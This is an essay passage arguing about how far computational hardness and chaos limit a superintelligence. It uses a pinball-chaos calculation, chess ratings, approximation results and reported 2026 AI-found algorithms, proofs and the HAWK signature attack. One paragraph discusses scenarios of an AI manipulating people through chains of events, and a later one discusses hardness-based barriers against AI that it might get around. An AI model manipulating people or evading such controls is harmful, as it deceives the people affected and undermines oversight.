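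A similar hardness result did not stop engineers from training neural networks. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with only three units can fit a given set of examples. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) stresses that this result concerns the worst case. People now train networks with many billions of parameters, and they usually find parameter values that are good enough, though they have no guarantee of finding the best ones.

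Even a sound proof about human behaviour would not rule out superintelligence, which has to outperform people rather than resemble them. The model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture may think very differently from a mathematician, but it still found the proof. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who argue that some AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that people who think so haven't tested the systems strictly enough. They may be right about whether the systems resemble people, but the model's proof is correct either way.

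### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A ceiling on ability is easier to establish. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for tasks where even unlimited intelligence would do little better than humans. Some tasks are too easy, such as noughts and crosses, which two careful adults will always draw. Others are so hard that nobody can do them well. Many of these involve chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. For example, a detailed weather forecast for more than about ten days ahead is worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place.

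Heninger (2023) analyzed a simplified pinball table. It has three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. There is no friction, and the player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the discs. Suppose two shots approach a disc along parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

- Because the disc is curved, the surfaces that they hit differ in angle by at least d/R.
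- The bounce doubles this difference, so the shots leave in directions at least 2d/R apart.
- By the time they reach the next disc, they are at least L × 2d/R apart, which is 5d.

An initial error d grows at least fivefold with each bounce, so after N bounces it is at least 5ᴺ × d. If d is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, the error reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. One shot could then hit the middle of a disc while the other missed it completely.

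Rearranging the formula gives the limit on how far ahead a player can predict the ball. The error reaches 2 cm after at most log(2 cm / d) ÷ log 5 bounces.

| Error at the start | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | about 2 |
| 1 micrometre | about 6 |
| 1 nanometre | about 10 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | about 12 |

Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely lets us predict only about four more bounces, much as a computer a thousand times faster can add only about ten sentences to a truth table. The gains stop at about the size of an atom, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that fixing the position more precisely would make the ball's speed less certain. A superintelligence might design better cameras and predict the eighth bounce better than we can, but not the twentieth. More thinking wouldn't help, because the geometry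 is simple enough for a schoolchild.

Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger noticed that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that return it to them, which mostly keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues similarly that if chaos made good plans impossible, people couldn't make them either. A planner can also remove the chaos. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, normally swings unpredictably, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

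In the LessWrong discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter objected that a lack of omniscience doesn't imply little room above humans. A useful superintelligence would look for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events. A roof, for example, is useful even though nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day next spring.

Heninger and Johnson thought that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which an AI makes someone speak in a slightly different tone to the next person they meet, which sets off a chain of events that no human could have foreseen. If brains amplify tiny differences, no AI could plan such a chain reliably. Cruder manipulation needs much less foresight, since a fraudster who phones a thousand people, for example, doesn't have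 to know which of them will believe him.

### Winning at chess without playing perfectly

Computational hardness might also limit a superintelligence. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed, Keith Adams argued that "intelligence" is too vague to support theorems, while complexity theory applies to every solver, however clever. He expected NP-complete problems to constrain a superintelligence just as they constrain us, and suggested that engineers could use hard problems to build barriers against AI, as cryptographers do against thieves. He concluded that fears of a godlike AI are too ill-defined to justify extreme measures.

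Adams is right that a superintelligence would face the same hard problems as we do, but we can conclude very little from that about how it would compare with us. Computing perfect play in chess might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which would take more than 10³⁴ years at 10¹⁸ steps a second, so no person or program can do it. But Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and for many years no human has been a match for the best programs. They examine promising moves and estimate who is ahead, without working out how the game must end.

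The gap can be large even when improvement takes a lot of computation. Under the usual rating system, a player who leads by 400 points can expect to score about ten points in eleven games. If each doubling of a program's thinking time adds 50 points, the program needs 256 times as much time to gain 400 points. The time needed grows exponentially with the rating, but a program that has enough time will win nearly every match.

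Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, argues that creating a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard as creating one of intelligence 1, and perhaps exponentially harder. He may well be right, but unless we know what one more unit of intelligence lets a mind do, we can't tell whether exponentially increasing difficulty would leave such a mind slightly ahead of us or far ahead.

The comparison with chess works best for contests. Someone who wants a weather forecast for next year gains little from a superintelligence whose forecasts are slightly better than people's but still poor. Chess also has fixed rules, which limit how strange good play can be. In *davidmanheim s shortform*, Manheim observed that people can still mostly follow what the program AlphaZero is doing, and wondered whether this would be true in less restricted subjects.

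### Good enough answers and ordinary cases

Most people who face a hard problem don't need a perfect answer. Few delivery companies, for example, would notice if a route were 1 per cent longer than necessary. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points on a flat map is NP-hard, but in the 1990s Sanjeev Arora showed that a polynomial-time method can find one that is at most 1 per cent longer, or within any other fixed percentage.

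For other problems, even a rough answer is hard to guarantee. One such problem is to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a long list, where each condition has the form "A or B or C". Setting each basic statement to true or false by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing noticeably more than seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for lists whose conditions can all be satisfied together. If P does not equal NP, no superintelligence could guarantee noticeably more than seven-eighths in polynomial time on every such list.

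The words "on every list" matter because real lists are often much easier than the worst case. SAT solvers rely on this. Similarly, finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein is NP-hard even in very simplified models, but the program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. It learned from measured shapes, and natural proteins are unlikely to be worst cases because a cell can't use a protein that takes too long to fold.

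Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances have brought us to "Optiland", its name for a world that has most of the benefits people expected from P = NP but where cryptographic codes remain unbroken. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results are about fully general solutions. That claim is too strong, because cryptographers choose problems that seem hard even for randomly picked keys, and a superintelligence that could not break a bank's code would face a practical limit.

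People with computers have already achieved the best possible result on some hard problems. Keld Helsgaun's route through 24,978 Swedish places is the shortest possible, so a superintelligence could have found it sooner but couldn't improve on it. The best chess programs may also be close to the best possible results. They draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, and if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a perfect player might seldom beat them. How far a superintelligence could surpass human ability therefore varies from task to task and doesn't depend only on how hard the task is.

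### Barriers that moved in 2026

Most supposed limits on computation are assumed because nobody has found a faster method. A mind that is better at finding methods could remove some of these limits, and in 2026 AI systems did. An OpenAI model refuted one of them, the exponential-time hypothesis, on 16 October. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that a Claude model refuted it independently on the same day. The algorithms behind both refutations are purely theoretical. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams asked OpenAI whether the result endangered encryption, and the company was reasonably confident that it did not.

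Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Many experts had thought n log n was the best possible. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) calls this probably the most shocking result of that day's release, but notes that the method isn't practical either.

In November OpenAI released an AI-written algorithm for linear programming, the problem of making the best use of limited resources. For example, a bakery might want to know how many loaves and cakes to make from a fixed amount of flour and oven time. Fast methods already existed, but their guaranteed maximum number of steps depended on how many digits the numbers had. For the new algorithm, that maximum depends only on how many products and limits there are. Such an algorithm is called strongly polynomial, and the researcher Sophie Huiberts counted finding one among the two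 big open problems in optimisation.

These three results are about guarantees for large inputs, but one attack affected a system people meant to use. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers should not be able to forge, and experts had examined it for two years. In July, three months after Adams recommended barriers made of hard problems, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack. The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, and the work cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

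The attack effectively halves the strength of a key, so one that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, that cuts the time from about ten trillion years to 18 seconds.

HAWK belongs to a family of schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a model also proved a new hardness result about lattices that summer. Given a lattice and another point, finding a lattice point even roughly as close to it as the closest one is hard. Like most hardness proofs, this one concerns the worst case, so it can't guarantee that a particular signature scheme is safe. A barrier against a superintelligence needs a problem that is hard for the keys actually used, and even then the superintelligence might find a way around it.

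### Barriers that someone has proved

AI systems have also proved limits on how fast some problems can be solved. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. For about 60 years, the standard method took n log n steps for n measurements. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced this to about n × √(log n) in November and proved that no method of the same general type can do better. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Even a superintelligence could therefore speed up the transform only modestly, unless it used a different type of computation.

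Matrix multiplication has a similar limit. Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for two n × n grids. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI's October method gets the exponent as close to 2.25 as you like, and that its November proof shows no exact method can have an exponent below 2.25. For 1,000 × 1,000 grids, n³ is a billion and n²·²⁵ is about 5.6 million. However, the new method has so much overhead that nobody has found a practical use for it.

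Proofs of this kind are rare, and most establish only low limits. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Williams noticed another result in the matrix proof. A circuit that checks a list of n items for duplicates needs at least n × (log n)ᵃ logic gates, for some fixed a above zero. This is only slightly more than n, but researchers had been trying to prove a bound like it for general circuits since the early 1970s. Showing that satisfiability has no fast method would require proving a bound that exceeds every power of n.

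The proofs of VP ≠ VNP do establish a bound that high for calculations made up of additions and multiplications. They concern two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid, both combine every product that takes one number from each row and column, and they differ only in some of the signs. A 20 × 20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. A shortcut gives its determinant in a few thousand steps, because the minus signs let most of the work cancel. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in n.

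So no mind, however intelligent, will find a shortcut of that kind for the permanent, but an estimate may be enough. If none of the numbers in the grid is negative, a randomised method that Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda published in 2001 can estimate the permanent as closely as you like in polynomial time.
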